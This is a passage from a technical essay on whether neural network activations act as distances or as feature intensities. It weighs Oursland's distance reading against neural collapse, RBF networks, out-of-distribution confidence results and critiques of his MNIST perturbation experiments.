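This description works better for unusual inputs. The input (40, 30) gives the example neuron a pre-activation of 230, although it is far from all the cats in the data. It is therefore correct to call this input "very unlike the dogs and rabbits" but not "very strongly a cat".

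However, the distance from a set of classes should mean the distance to the nearest one, and a single neuron measures only the distance to a flat surface. These distances can differ when the other classes do not all lie on one flat surface. The argument also makes the distance reading very hard to refute. Every feature has a complement, so if high outputs for cats count as distance from non-cats, any pattern of outputs would fit the reading.

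Oursland prefers the distance description because Mahalanobis distance has a clear statistical meaning, whereas he found no statistical measure of intensity with a linear formula. He jokes that such a measure would need a "principal disponent", which he compares to Bigfoot. But the matched filter is a linear measure of how much signal an input contains, and the odds between two clusters provide another example. Suppose two equally common normal (bell-shaped) clusters on a line both have variance 4, with means of 3 and 7. The logarithm of the odds that a point x belongs to the second cluster is half the difference between the squared Mahalanobis distances:

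½ · ((x − 3)² / 4 − (x − 7)² / 4) = x − 5

The squares of x cancel, which leaves a neuron with weight 1 and bias −5. Its zero surface is at x = 5, halfway between the clusters and not at the mean of either. At x = 7 its output is 2, which means odds of e² to 1, or a probability of 88%. Although the formula is built from two distances, a larger output means more confidence, as the intensity reading describes.

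### Units that measure distance to a point

Radial basis function (RBF) networks, which date from the 1980s, contain units that measure the distance to a single point directly. A typical unit has a centre c and a width s:

output = exp(−||x − c||² / (2s²))

The table compares a unit with centre (2, 1) and width 2 with the absolute-value neuron from the earlier examples.

| Input | Absolute-value neuron | RBF unit |
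|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (−2, 4) | 0 | 0.04 |
| (4, 3) | 14 | 0.37 |
| (40, 30) | 230 | Almost 0 |

The RBF unit distinguishes (2, 1) from (−2, 4), which the neuron can't do. Its exponential turns a distance of zero into the largest possible output, so larger activations mean closer matches, as in the intensity reading. Measuring distance and treating small activations as matches are therefore separate choices.

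Far from the centre, the output is so flat that training gets almost no signal about which way to move the centre. Oursland raises this problem of vanishing gradients and suggests a conversion that needs less computation, ReLU(−|z| + bound). With a bound of 2, the output of the neuron with mean 3 and standard deviation 2 would be 2 at x = 3 and fall linearly to 0 at x = −1 and x = 7. Like the exponential, this function is flat further out.

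In the February 2025 paper, Oursland built a layer called OffsetL2, which he tested on handwritten digits. Each of its units computes

y = ||α ⊙ (x − μ)||

where μ is a learned point and α holds one learned scale for each coordinate. If the preceding layer has already turned the data to align with the principal axes, this is the full Mahalanobis distance. Unlike an RBF unit, it outputs zero for a perfect match.

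### Logits as negative distances

Oursland has since extended the distance reading from trained neurons to the training process. Suppose a network computes the distances d₁, …, d_K of an input from K prototypes. His paper on implicit EM considers the quantity

L = log(e^(−d₁) + … + e^(−d_K))

This has the form log-sum-exp, and −L is a smooth version of the smallest distance. For distances of 1, 2 and 4, −L is 0.65. It is always at most the smallest distance and at least that distance minus log K, so raising L moves at least one prototype closer to the input.

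Changing dᵢ changes only one term of the sum, and the derivative of that term is −e^(−dᵢ). Differentiating the logarithm divides this by the whole sum:

∂L/∂dᵢ = −e^(−dᵢ) / (e^(−d₁) + … + e^(−d_K)) = −rᵢ

The numbers rᵢ are positive and add up to 1. For the distances 1, 2 and 4, they are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. Statisticians call them responsibilities when they fit a mixture of clusters to data with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. EM first estimates how responsible each cluster is for each data point, then refits each cluster, weighting the points by these responsibilities. The identity implies that gradient descent weights its updates in the same way without a separate estimation step. Oursland acknowledges that the two methods follow different paths during training.

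The July 2026 revision of the paper describes the identity as a special case of Fisher's identity, a classical result from the EM literature. Oursland adds the observation that common training losses have this form. He also states that the algebra holds for any numbers dᵢ, whatever they mean. Calling the rᵢ responsibilities requires reading the dᵢ as distances, so the identity is not evidence for that reading.

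In a classifier, the algebra does little to constrain how activations are interpreted as distances. Oursland sets each distance equal to the negative of a logit, one of the classifier's final scores, so logits of −1, −2 and −4 correspond to distances of 1, 2 and 4, and the responsibilities are the class probabilities. If the second class is correct, training pushes the first prototype away with strength 0.705 and pulls the second closer with strength 0.741. But logits of 5, 4 and 2 give the same probabilities and the same updates, because softmax depends only on differences. Subtracting these logits from 6 gives distances of 1, 2 and 4, while subtracting them from 5 gives 0, 1 and 3. The choice of constant is arbitrary, but only the second places the input exactly on a prototype.

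Oursland treats Mahalanobis distance as special here because it comes from the logarithm of a normal distribution's density, so he argues that taking the exponential recovers the density. But that density falls as e^(−d²/2), while his formula uses e^(−d). Between d = 1 and d = 3, the first falls by a factor of 55 and the second by a factor of 7.4. Setting dᵢ to half the squared distance would remove the mismatch, but a linear layer followed by an absolute value doesn't compute squares.

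If logits are negative distances, a high logit means a close match, as it does on the intensity reading, so the two readings differ only by a minus sign at the output of a classifier. The identity doesn't settle how to read the hidden neurons either. The training signal that reaches a hidden neuron combines the errors of all the classes, each multiplied by one of the neuron's outgoing weights. These weights can be positive or negative, so training can raise one neuron's output on a class and lower another neuron's output on the same class.

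## Where the readings agree and where they differ

A large activation can indicate both a close match and a large distance, because the match is to the weight vector and the distance is from the surface where the pre-activation is zero. A neuron's pre-activation grows as the input moves away from that surface in the direction of the weights. If all inputs have the same length, it also grows as the input moves closer to the weight vector.

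### Dot product and distance

Multiplying out the squared distance between an input x and a weight vector w gives

||x − w||² = (x − w)·(x − w) = ||x||² + ||w||² − 2w·x

When both lengths are fixed, only the last term can change, so a larger dot product always means a smaller distance. The cosine produces the same ranking. For the weights (0.6, 0.8), with no bias and inputs of length 1:

| Input | Pre-activation | Distance from w | Distance from −w | Distance from the zero surface |
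|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.89 | 1.79 | 0.6 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The first input matches the weights perfectly, and no other input of length 1 is further from the zero surface on that side. Supporters of the template and distance readings can both describe this input correctly, but they disagree about whether the neuron has learned something located at w or on the zero surface.

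An absolute-value neuron outputs 1 for both the first and last inputs, although they are opposites. Its output is therefore the distance from the zero surface but does not measure closeness to w.

Maruyama, Girosi and Poggio (1992), in *A Connection between GRBF and MLP*, showed that for normalised inputs, ordinary multilayer networks are radial function networks, whose units respond to the distance from a centre. They interpreted the weights as centres and therefore as templates. The identity shows why. If w and x both have length 1 and the bias is −0.5, the pre-activation is

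z = 0.5 − ||x − w||² / 2

After ReLU, the output is 0.5 when the input equals w and falls to zero at a distance of 1 from w. A typical radial basis function unit has a bell-shaped response, but both units respond most strongly at the centre.

The result is old, but it applies to many current transformers because RMSNorm gives every vector the same length before applying the learned gains. If we multiply a neuron's weights by those gains, ranking inputs by pre-activation gives the same order as ranking the normalised vectors by their closeness to the adjusted weights.

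The distance can be measured from either w or −w. For vectors of length 1, the squared distances from these two points always add up to 4, so the neuron's output rises as the input gets closer to w and farther from −w.

### Choosing the nearest template

A layer can also find the nearest of several templates when neither the inputs nor the templates have a fixed length. All units in the layer receive the same input, so ||x||² is the same for each of them and can't affect which template is nearest. What remains of the identity is ||wⱼ||² − 2wⱼ·x. The nearest template is the one that makes this smallest, which is also the one with the highest value of

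wⱼ·x − ||wⱼ||² / 2

This is an ordinary pre-activation with the bias −||wⱼ||² / 2. Suppose the templates are (1, 0) and (3, 0) and the input is (1.2, 0). The raw dot products are 1.2 and 3.6, so the farther template scores higher. Adding the biases, −0.5 and −4.5, changes the scores to 0.7 and −0.9, so the nearer template now scores higher.

The correction lets us compare different units' scores on one input, but not one unit's scores on different inputs. For the input (12, 0), the first unit's corrected score rises from 0.7 to 11.5, even though the input's distance from the template also rises, from 0.2 to 11.

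The length of the input also cancels when a network divides the output of each bell-shaped unit by the sum of all the outputs. For two such units on a line, with centres 3 and 7 and width 2, the second unit's share of the total is

1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 5)))

This is the neuron from the earlier example of odds between two clusters, followed by a sigmoid activation function. *The Normalized Radial Basis Function Neural Network* shows more generally that, for one-dimensional inputs, a network of this type can be rewritten as an ordinary multilayer network, and vice versa.

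In the memory models that Millidge and colleagues tested, the advantage of distance over the dot product depended on the images. In one experiment, they blacked out the top half of each image, added noise and tested whether a model could retrieve the original. Manhattan distance and the dot product did about equally well on handwritten digits, but Manhattan distance did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and much better on a more varied set of photographs. The dot product needed careful normalisation, although it worked relatively well with very heavy random noise.

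A nearest-template description of a classifier also doesn't show that training stored those templates. With the biases above, the boundary between (1, 0) and (3, 0) is the line x₁ = 2. The same line lies halfway between (0, 5) and (4, 5), and between infinitely many other pairs. To find out whether a classifier's templates correspond to anything in the data, researchers have to compare them with the data.

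### Neural collapse

For the final layer of many image classifiers, the templates do correspond to class averages. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies almost every training image correctly. They trained 480 networks from three families on seven image datasets and examined the features, the vectors that enter the final layer. They observed four changes, which they called neural collapse:

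- The features of training images from the same class gather around their average, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The final layer's weight vector for each class comes to point in the direction of that class's mean.
- The classifier increasingly chooses the class whose mean is nearest.

With C classes, the cosine between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1), so the means end up 120 degrees apart for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.

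Suppose three classes have fully collapsed, with an overall mean of zero and weights equal to the class means. For an image with the feature vector (0.8, 0.3), the scores and distances are:

| Class mean and weight vector | Dot product | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.14 | 1.42 |
| (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.66 | 1.75 |

The weight vectors have equal lengths, so the bias −||w||² / 2 would lower every score by the same amount and can be left out. The mean nearest to the input then has the highest dot product.

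A collapsed classifier can fit both readings at once. Papyan and colleagues derived the best final layer for a network trained with squared error, where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the example, their formula gives the first class a score of

(2/3)x₁ + 1/3

This score is 1 at the class's own mean and 0 at the means of the other two classes. The weight vector is a template for the class, while the surface where the score is zero passes through the means of all the other classes, which fits Oursland's description of a neuron that measures distance from everything else. But most classifiers train with cross-entropy, a loss computed from softmax probabilities, so a score of zero has no special meaning, as with the logits in the previous section.

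### How general is neural collapse?

Later work supports neural collapse more strongly on training data than on new data. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that researchers have observed it in many datasets and architectures, and that it is a matter of degree. It begins before the network reaches zero training error and continues gradually afterwards. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that it depends on, among other things, the loss, the training dynamics and the size of the network relative to the data.

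In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) repeated the measurements on five image datasets. They divided the spread of features within classes by the spread between class means, so a value near zero indicates collapse. The ratio became very small for training images in many settings, though not all, but it never became negligible for test images.

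This is consistent with the finding by Papyan and colleagues that the classifier and the nearest-mean rule disagreed on fewer and fewer test images. The feature vector (0.8, 0.3) is some distance from every class mean, but the two rules still agree on it. Once the weights match class means of equal length, the two rules agree on every feature vector, however widely the test images scatter.

Collapse can also discard useful information. Hui and colleagues trained networks to distinguish odd digits from even ones, then retrained them to recognise all ten digits. Networks that had collapsed more in the first task did worse in the second. If every odd digit had the same feature vector, no final layer could tell a 3 from a 7.

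Evidence about collapse in earlier layers is limited. Hui and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on only 1,000 digits and found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, and the first hidden layer least. They call this result preliminary. They also note that a model trained for less than one full pass through its data doesn't fit its training set closely enough to collapse. Developers often trained models on internet text this way at the time, so results from image classifiers may not carry over to language models.

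### The next layer can reverse the sign

The cats and dogs from earlier show how completely later weights can hide which kind of measure a neuron has learned, as Oursland warned they could. The neuron's pre-activation is z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10, which is 14 for cats and 0 for dogs. Two small networks can use this direction in opposite ways:

- Network A has the activation a = max(0, z), a cat score of a − 7 and a dog score of 7 − a.
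- Network B has the activation a′ = max(0, 14 − z), a cat score of 7 − a′ and a dog score of a′ − 7.

| Input | z | Activation in A | Activation in B | Cat score in A | Cat score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, (4, 3) | 14 | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Halfway, (3, 2) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog, (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 14 | −7 | −7 |
| (8, 6) | 38 | 38 | 0 | 31 | 7 |
| (0, 0) | −10 | 0 | 24 | −7 | −17 |

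When z is between 0 and 14, the two networks give identical scores, although cats produce the largest activation in one and zero in the other. We therefore can't tell from a single neuron's values which reading is right.

Ablation doesn't show which reading is correct either, as with the tree units earlier. When the activation is set to zero, network A classifies every input as a dog and network B classifies every input as a cat. This shows how the next layer uses a zero, but it is consistent with both readings.

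The last two rows differ from the others because the networks give the same outputs on the data but not outside it. Where a neuron's output keeps growing can therefore matter, even when the two readings are only different descriptions of its output on familiar inputs.

### What the readings predict

The readings make different predictions only if their advocates also commit to claims about the data or the later layers. The most useful claims are:

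| | Distance reading | Intensity reading |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the zero surface | Through the centre of a cluster, or at its edge for ReLU | Between inputs with the feature and inputs without it |
| Inputs with pre-activations near zero | Alike | Mixed |
| Inputs with the largest outputs | Possibly mixed | Alike |
| Most damaging change to the neuron | Moving its zero surface | Distorting its largest outputs |
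| Large output for an unfamiliar input | Very unlike the prototype | The feature is very strongly present |

The most direct test between the readings is where the zero surface lies. Oursland expects the zero surfaces to pass through the cluster's mean, whichever set of axes the layer has learned. A histogram of pre-activations for one class would then be centred on zero. If zero instead separates two classes, the histogram for all inputs should have a dip at zero.

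A peak at zero isn't enough on its own to support the distance reading, because neurons with random weights can produce one too. A weighted sum of many inputs often has a bell-shaped distribution, and its peak will be near zero if the data have a mean of zero and the bias is small. Researchers therefore have to compare trained neurons with random directions and check whether the surface where the weighted sum plus bias equals zero passes closer to the mean of a particular class than chance would explain.

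A second test is to compare the inputs at both ends of a neuron's range. If the inputs that produce outputs near zero mostly belong to one class and those that produce the largest outputs come from many classes, the distance reading describes the neuron better. The reverse result favours the intensity reading. The test can't distinguish the two readings in the example with only cats and dogs, because each end contains a single class. For ReLU neurons, researchers again have to use pre-activations instead of outputs.

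Perturbation tests are harder to interpret than the table suggests. Oursland has changed the scale and position of activations in small networks to see which changes reduce accuracy. But networks A and B would give similar results in such a test, even though the activation is large for cats in A and zero for cats in B. Doubling the activation leaves cats and dogs correctly classified in both networks, while adding 10 makes A classify dogs as cats and B classify cats as dogs. Such a result shows that the later layer relies on the position of zero, but not what zero represents.

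### Confidence far from the data

The choice between dot products and distances can change how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. With dot products, a classifier's confidence (the probability it assigns to its most likely class) can rise towards 100% as an input moves away from all the training data.

For example, with templates (1, 0) and (3, 0) and the nearest-template biases, the second score exceeds the first by 2x₁ − 4, which grows linearly with x₁. The last column applies softmax to the outputs of two bell-shaped units of width 1 centred on the same templates.

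| Input | Distance to the nearest template | Confidence, linear scores | Confidence, bell-shaped units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0) | 0.5 | 73% | 64% |
| (5, 0) | 2 | 99.8% | 53% |
| (25, 0) | 22 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Choosing the nearest template doesn't prevent overconfidence. Replacing the linear scores with negative half squared distances would give the same probabilities, because ||x||² cancels. The network can use distance to detect that (25, 0) is unfamiliar only if it keeps the smallest distance, 22, and not just the fact that the second template is nearer. The bell-shaped units keep this information, since both outputs fall to zero and the classifier favors neither class.

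*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved both results for much larger networks. A ReLU network has finitely many of the linear regions described earlier, so an input moving outwards along a straight line from the origin eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, every class score changes at a constant rate. The gap between the fastest-growing score and the others keeps widening, so the probability of that class approaches 100%.

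The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical weights in any region. Network B breaks this condition because its only neuron is off along the direction of (8, 6), so both class scores stay constant and the confidence stops rising. Hein and colleagues consider such a coincidence hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, where there are many neurons and all the differences between two classes would have to disappear at once.

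For radial basis function networks, they proved that the class probabilities become nearly equal far from all the centres, and gave a formula for the distance required. For the two bell-shaped units above, the formula guarantees each class a probability between 49% and 51% once the input is at a distance of about 3 from both centres.

Hein and colleagues also measured the average confidence of four trained ReLU networks on each network's own test images and on blurred random noise. In a separate test, they multiplied random images by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%.

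| Training data | Confidence on test images | Confidence on noise | Median factor for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 |

The enlarged images usually had pixel values outside the permitted range, and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to ordinary images, whose pixel values are bounded. But when Hein and colleagues moved the values back into range, the networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images.

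Hein and colleagues trained networks to be unsure about noise, including noise altered to make them as confident as possible. This reduced the overconfidence but didn't eliminate it. For CIFAR-10, confidence on ordinary noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, and the median factor by which inputs had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. For CIFAR-100, the factor didn't change.

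These were small image networks by today's standards, and the theorem doesn't cover transformers with RMSNorm. RMSNorm removes one cause of overconfidence by stopping a vector's length alone from raising the scores, but a vector in an unfamiliar direction can still produce a high score.

### Using distance to detect unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can also compute a distance from a network's features, even if no single neuron measures one. In 2018, Lee and colleagues proposed a method that computes the mean feature vector of each class and a single covariance matrix shared by all classes. For a new image, it finds the Mahalanobis distance from the image's features to the nearest class mean, and rejects the image as unfamiliar if this distance is too large. Because the method uses the whole feature vector, its success would show that the features carry information about familiarity, but not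 that individual neurons measure distance.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the method on 44 image classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, using five sets of unfamiliar images. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. The average was 42.5%, compared with 52.7% for a method that rejects images when the classifier's confidence is low. The distance method therefore did better overall, but its performance varied widely between models.

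Much of the variation came from the length of the feature vectors. In models where the method did badly, images with short feature vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether they were familiar or not. Unfamiliar images often had short vectors, so the method classified them as familiar. When Müller and Hein lengthened the feature vectors of unfamiliar images, the method detected more of them. Shortening the vectors had the opposite effect.

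As a simplified example, suppose one class has features in the direction (1, 0) and another in the direction (0, 1). The features vary greatly in length, the class means are (6, 0) and (0, 6), and the shared standard deviation is 3 in every direction. A blank image with features (1, 1) is 1.7 standard deviations from either mean. A member of the first class with features (12, 0) is 2 standard deviations from its own mean, so it looks less familiar than the blank image.

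Müller and Hein solve this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances. In the example, the genuine image becomes (1, 0), exactly at its class mean, and the blank image becomes (0.71, 0.71). If the standard deviation of the normalised features is 0.1, the blank image is now about 7.7 standard deviations from either mean.

Across the 44 models, this change reduced the share of unfamiliar images that got through from 42.5% to 34.9%. For one model, SwinV2-B, it fell from 58.2% to 31.3% on a dataset from which researchers had removed images of ImageNet classes. The method also became better at rejecting synthetic images such as noise and plain colours. Müller and Hein tested 17 types and counted a failure when at least 10% of the images got through.

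| Model | Failures without normalisation | Failures with normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 | 5 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| SwinV2 | 10 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| ViT-CLIP | 14 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The norm confound therefore has a counterpart for distances: a short feature vector can get a small Mahalanobis distance despite belonging to no class.

Three of the 44 models did slightly worse after normalisation discarded length. In two of them, the lengths already varied about as much as the Mahalanobis method assumes, so normalisation had little to correct.

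## Tests of the distance reading on small networks

Oursland has used small networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to study what individual neurons measure. In his paper on implicit EM, he cites two of these studies as direct tests of the distance reading.

### Scaling, clipping and shifting

For the first study, published in November 2024, Oursland trained networks with one hidden layer of either ReLU or absolute-value neurons, training each kind 20 times for 5,000 passes through the data. He then changed the hidden neurons' pre-activations in one of three ways, without retraining. Scaling multiplied all of them by one factor, clipping replaced every value above a limit with the limit, and shifting added a constant to each neuron's pre-activation. He reasoned that scaling and clipping would disturb large activations, which matter on the intensity reading, while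 shifting would move the zero surfaces, which matter on the distance reading.

The table gives the average accuracy on the training images, which Oursland used because he wanted to test the features learned from them.

| Change to the pre-activations | ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.33% | 99.99% |
| Scaled to 10% | 98.10% | 99.98% |
| Scaled to 1% | 75.33% | 94.76% |
| Clipped at 50% of the maximum | 98.14% | 99.60% |
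| Clipped at 10% of the maximum | 87.56% | 71.05% |
| Shifted by +2% of the range | 98.14% | 98.85% |
| Shifted by +10% of the range | 96.31% | 81.40% |
| Shifted by +25% of the range | 81.60% | 23.43% |

Oursland concluded that both networks rely on distances, because small shifts lowered their accuracy while a tenfold reduction in scale hardly did. He found the evidence from scaling and clipping less conclusive than the evidence from shifts.

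The clipping results don't fit Oursland's conclusion well. Clipping activations at 10% of their maximum lowered accuracy by 10.8 points in the ReLU networks and 28.9 points in the absolute-value networks, more than a 10% shift did in either. Limits of 50% or more did little harm, so he calls the networks robust to clipping, but such limits change very few values. If a neuron's pre-activations follow a bell curve around zero, only about 2% of those produced by MNIST's 60,000 training images exceed half the maximum, while about a third exceed a tenth of it.

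Clipping also isn't a pure test of intensity in the absolute-value networks. Oursland applied the limit before the activation function, so it affected only positive pre-activations. With a limit of 1, a pre-activation of 10 produces an output of 1, but a pre-activation of −10 still produces 10. The neuron then gives different outputs for inputs equally far from its zero surface.

### Why scaling does so little

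ReLU and the absolute value are both homogeneous, which means that multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If every hidden activation shrinks to a fraction s of its value, the score for class k becomes

s(vₖ·a) + cₖ

where a is the vector of original activations, vₖ holds the weights for the class and cₖ is its final bias. Without final biases, all ten scores would shrink by the same factor and the same class would always win. This holds whether large activations mean a strong feature, a distance or nothing at all.

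The final biases don't shrink with the weighted sums, so relative to those sums they count ten times as much when s is 10% and a hundred times as much when it is 1%. Suppose the weighted sums for two classes are normally 3 and 2, and their final biases are 0 and 0.05. The scores are then 3 and 2.05. At 10% they are 0.3 and 0.25, so the first class still wins, but at 1% they are 0.03 and 0.07, so the second class wins.

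This could explain why accuracy fell at 1% but not at 1000%, where the biases count a tenth as much as usual. Oursland suggests instead that accuracy fell at 1% because the activations became as small as those that carry distance information. Training the networks without final biases would distinguish between the two explanations, because scaling could then not affect accuracy.

Oursland also considers whether the last step of the loss function, which normalises the scores, hides the effect of scaling. Accuracy depends only on which score is highest, so the result can be explained without that step.

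### Why a shift does more harm

An intensity code can be just as sensitive to a shift. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, the first responding strongly to cats and the second to dogs. The network's cat score is the first neuron's activation, and its dog score is twice the second neuron's activation. For one picture of a cat, the activations are 5 and 1.

| Change | Activations | Cat score | Dog score | Answer |
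|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 1 | 5 | 2 | Cat |
| Scaled to 10% | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Cat |
| Shifted by +4 | 9 and 5 | 9 | 10 | Dog |
| Clipped at 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 | Dog |

This network is built to use intensities, but it shows the same pattern as Oursland's networks. Scaling preserves the ratio between the activations. The shift adds 4 to the cat score and 8 to the dog score for every picture in which both neurons are active, which has the same effect as changing the final biases at random. The relative values here reflect only how strongly each neuron responds, although Oursland remarks that information in the relative values of neurons begins to sound like a distance metric.

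Absolute-value networks are sensitive to shifts for another reason. A shift of 1 changes pre-activations of 5 and −5 to 6 and −4. A ReLU neuron's outputs change from 5 and 0 to 6 and 0, while an absolute-value neuron's change from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4. The next layer has learned to treat those two inputs alike, and changing its biases can't correct both errors because they are in opposite directions. Oursland attributes the greater sensitivity to absolute-value neurons each selecting a single cluster, so that a shift makes them select a different one. But the arithmetic above is a reason to expect greater sensitivity even if the neurons have learned no cluster.

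Oursland's shifts also included some scaling. According to his description, a shift of p replaces the pre-activation z with

(1 − p)z + pr = (1 − p)(z + pr / (1 − p))

where r is the neuron's range over the data. The factor outside the bracket hardly matters, by the argument about scaling, so the effective shift is p / (1 − p). Shifts labelled −50% and +25% both move the zero surface by a third of the range, in opposite directions. In the absolute-value networks, they left similar accuracies of 21.78% and 23.43%. At +100%, z disappears from the formula and the hidden layer has the same output for every image. The accuracies of just under 10% at that setting are therefore inevitable on any reading.

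### The statistics and an outside review

Oursland writes that the small changes in accuracy between 10% and 200% of normal scale weren't statistically significant, but his table gives a p-value of 0.0000000029 for the ReLU networks at 10% scale, far below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The p-values probably don't come from comparing each changed network with the unchanged one. The unchanged networks have p-values too, 0.0017 in the scaling table for ReLU and even smaller ones in the tables for clipping and shifting, although comparing a network with itself should show no difference. The t-values change sign as accuracy rises, which suggests that the tests compared each setting with an average over many settings. The accuracies are still informative without these tests.

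Oursland also posted the study on Qeios, a preprint site that publishes reviews openly. Valle (2025), in *Review of: "Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics"*, found the topic intriguing but asked for more mathematical rigour. Oursland had admitted that "intensity" has no agreed definition. Valle replied that the distance metric also needs a clearer definition, and that its connection with shifting, scaling and clipping is unclear.

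Valle also checked the code, which has 128 hidden neurons, although the paper's formula implies 784. Valle could not find a value for the range r, which sets the size of the shifts, and the paper gives two formulas for the scale. One of them, (1 − p)r, would change the networks even at p = 0, where there is no shift. Their accuracy at p = 0 is unchanged, so the r in that formula is probably a misprint. Valle doubted that results from networks with one hidden layer extend to modern deep networks.

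### Better controls

A fairer test of intensity would multiply each neuron's pre-activation by a different random factor, say between 0.5 and 2. This leaves every zero surface in place but changes the relative sizes of the activations. In the cat and dog example, factors of 0.5 and 2 change the activations from 5 and 1 to 2.5 and 2. The scores become 2.5 and 4, so the network misclassifies the input.

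After a shift, an experimenter could retrain only the ten final biases. If a ReLU neuron is active for every image before and after the shift, the new biases can undo the shift exactly. Any remaining loss of accuracy would come from neurons whose zero regions had changed, and that loss is closer to what Oursland wanted to measure.

The changes also need to be comparable in size. Vardhan and Teja compared changes of length and direction by moving vectors equal distances, and the same method would work here. Repeating all the tests on a network with random hidden weights, where only the output layer is trained, would show whether the sensitivity depends on learned features.

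Neither this study nor the next reports the more direct test of whether the zero surfaces pass closer to the digit-class means than they would by chance.

### Forcing the outputs to be large or small

In the second study, published in February 2025, Oursland changed the output layer so that the correct digit had to produce either a large output or a small one. The usual loss function rewards a network for giving the correct class the highest score. Oursland again trained each design 20 times, with 128 hidden neurons.

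In ReLU2 and Abs2, he applied the activation function a second time, to the ten outputs. The outputs then can't be negative, and the correct digit must have the largest one. In ReLU2-Neg and Abs2-Neg, he then reversed the sign of the outputs, so the correct digit's output must be near zero before the reversal. He removed the final biases because they could have allowed the networks to get around the constraint.

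If networks favour distances, the second pair of designs should do better. The table shows average test accuracy with standard deviations.

| Requirement for the correct digit | ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score, no other constraint | 96.62% ± 0.17 | 95.87% ± 0.22 |
| Largest non-negative output (ReLU2, Abs2) | 56.31% ± 19.31 | 95.95% ± 0.17 |
| Smallest non-negative output (ReLU2-Neg, Abs2-Neg) | 96.46% ± 0.17 | 92.25% ± 2.07 |

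The ReLU designs fit the prediction, but the absolute-value designs contradict it. Oursland acknowledges that the absolute-value result complicates his hypothesis. The pattern was the same when he repeated the experiment with final biases. ReLU2 reached only 39.94%, compared with 94.92% for ReLU2-Neg, while Abs2 reached 95.38%, compared with 90.53% for Abs2-Neg.

The unconstrained ReLU network, which has to give the correct digit its highest score, was the most accurate of the six. A ReLU network can therefore be accurate when correct answers get large outputs, so the failure of ReLU2 needs a more specific explanation.

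### Dead output units

A ReLU unit is dead if its pre-activation is negative for every input. It always outputs zero, and because ReLU's gradient is also zero there, training can't make it active again by changing its own weights. Oursland found that 33% of ReLU2's output units never activated and that 53.5% activated for fewer than 5% of inputs.

These figures alone nearly account for the low accuracy. A dead output can't be the largest unless all the others are zero too. An output that activates for fewer than 5% of images can recognise at most about half of its digit's images, since each digit makes up about 10% of the data. If the 53.5% includes the dead units, these two limits cap accuracy at about 57%, apart from images for which every output is zero.

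ReLU2-Neg avoids the problem even though it uses the same function. Reversing the sign of a ReLU output gives

−max(0, w·h) = min(0, −w·h)

where h is the vector of hidden activations. With v = −w, this is an ordinary class score, v·h, with a ceiling at zero. ReLU2 puts a floor there instead.

| Ordinary score | ReLU2 | ReLU2-Neg |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −3 | 0 | −3 |

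Oursland attributes the dead units to the 90% of images that show a different digit from the one a given output represents. That output should be low for these images, so they push its score down in both designs. This moves the score towards ReLU's flat region, where learning stops, in ReLU2, but away from it in ReLU2-Neg. The location of the flat region can therefore explain the difference between the designs without any preference for distances.

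Abs2's accuracy supports this explanation, since it matched that of the unconstrained version. Abs2 must also give the correct digit its largest output, but an absolute-value unit has no flat region, so it can't die in this way. Replacing ReLU2's output function with a leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative values, would test the explanation directly.

Oursland's XOR report gives similar evidence. He traced the frequent failures of its ReLU pairs to "dead" data points that gave the units no training signal. Removing these points from the starting configurations raised the success rate from 58% to 98%, and further limits on the starting position raised it to 100%. Starting the two units as mirror images worked in 98.4% of runs. The remaining runs started at right angles to the solution, where the gradient was zero. These changes all helped the units start learning without altering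 what a zero output meant.

### Why Abs2-Neg did worse

Oursland attributes the weak results of Abs2-Neg to its zero surface having to pass through the ideal prototype of a digit and 127 other points, some of which may lie closer to other digits. He argues that Abs2 has more freedom because it can choose any of nine other digits in each of 128 dimensions, which gives 9¹²⁸ combinations.

This count treats the choices as independent, but they all have to fit on one flat surface. An output unit has 128 weights in either design, so both designs can form the same surfaces. The difference must come from what training requires of the surface. In Abs2-Neg, all the images of a digit must lie near the surface, with the other digits on either side. In ReLU2-Neg, a digit's images can lie anywhere on one side of it. This looser requirement may explain why ReLU2-Neg did better, but it also means that its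 zeros do not identify a prototype.

### Distance to a learned point

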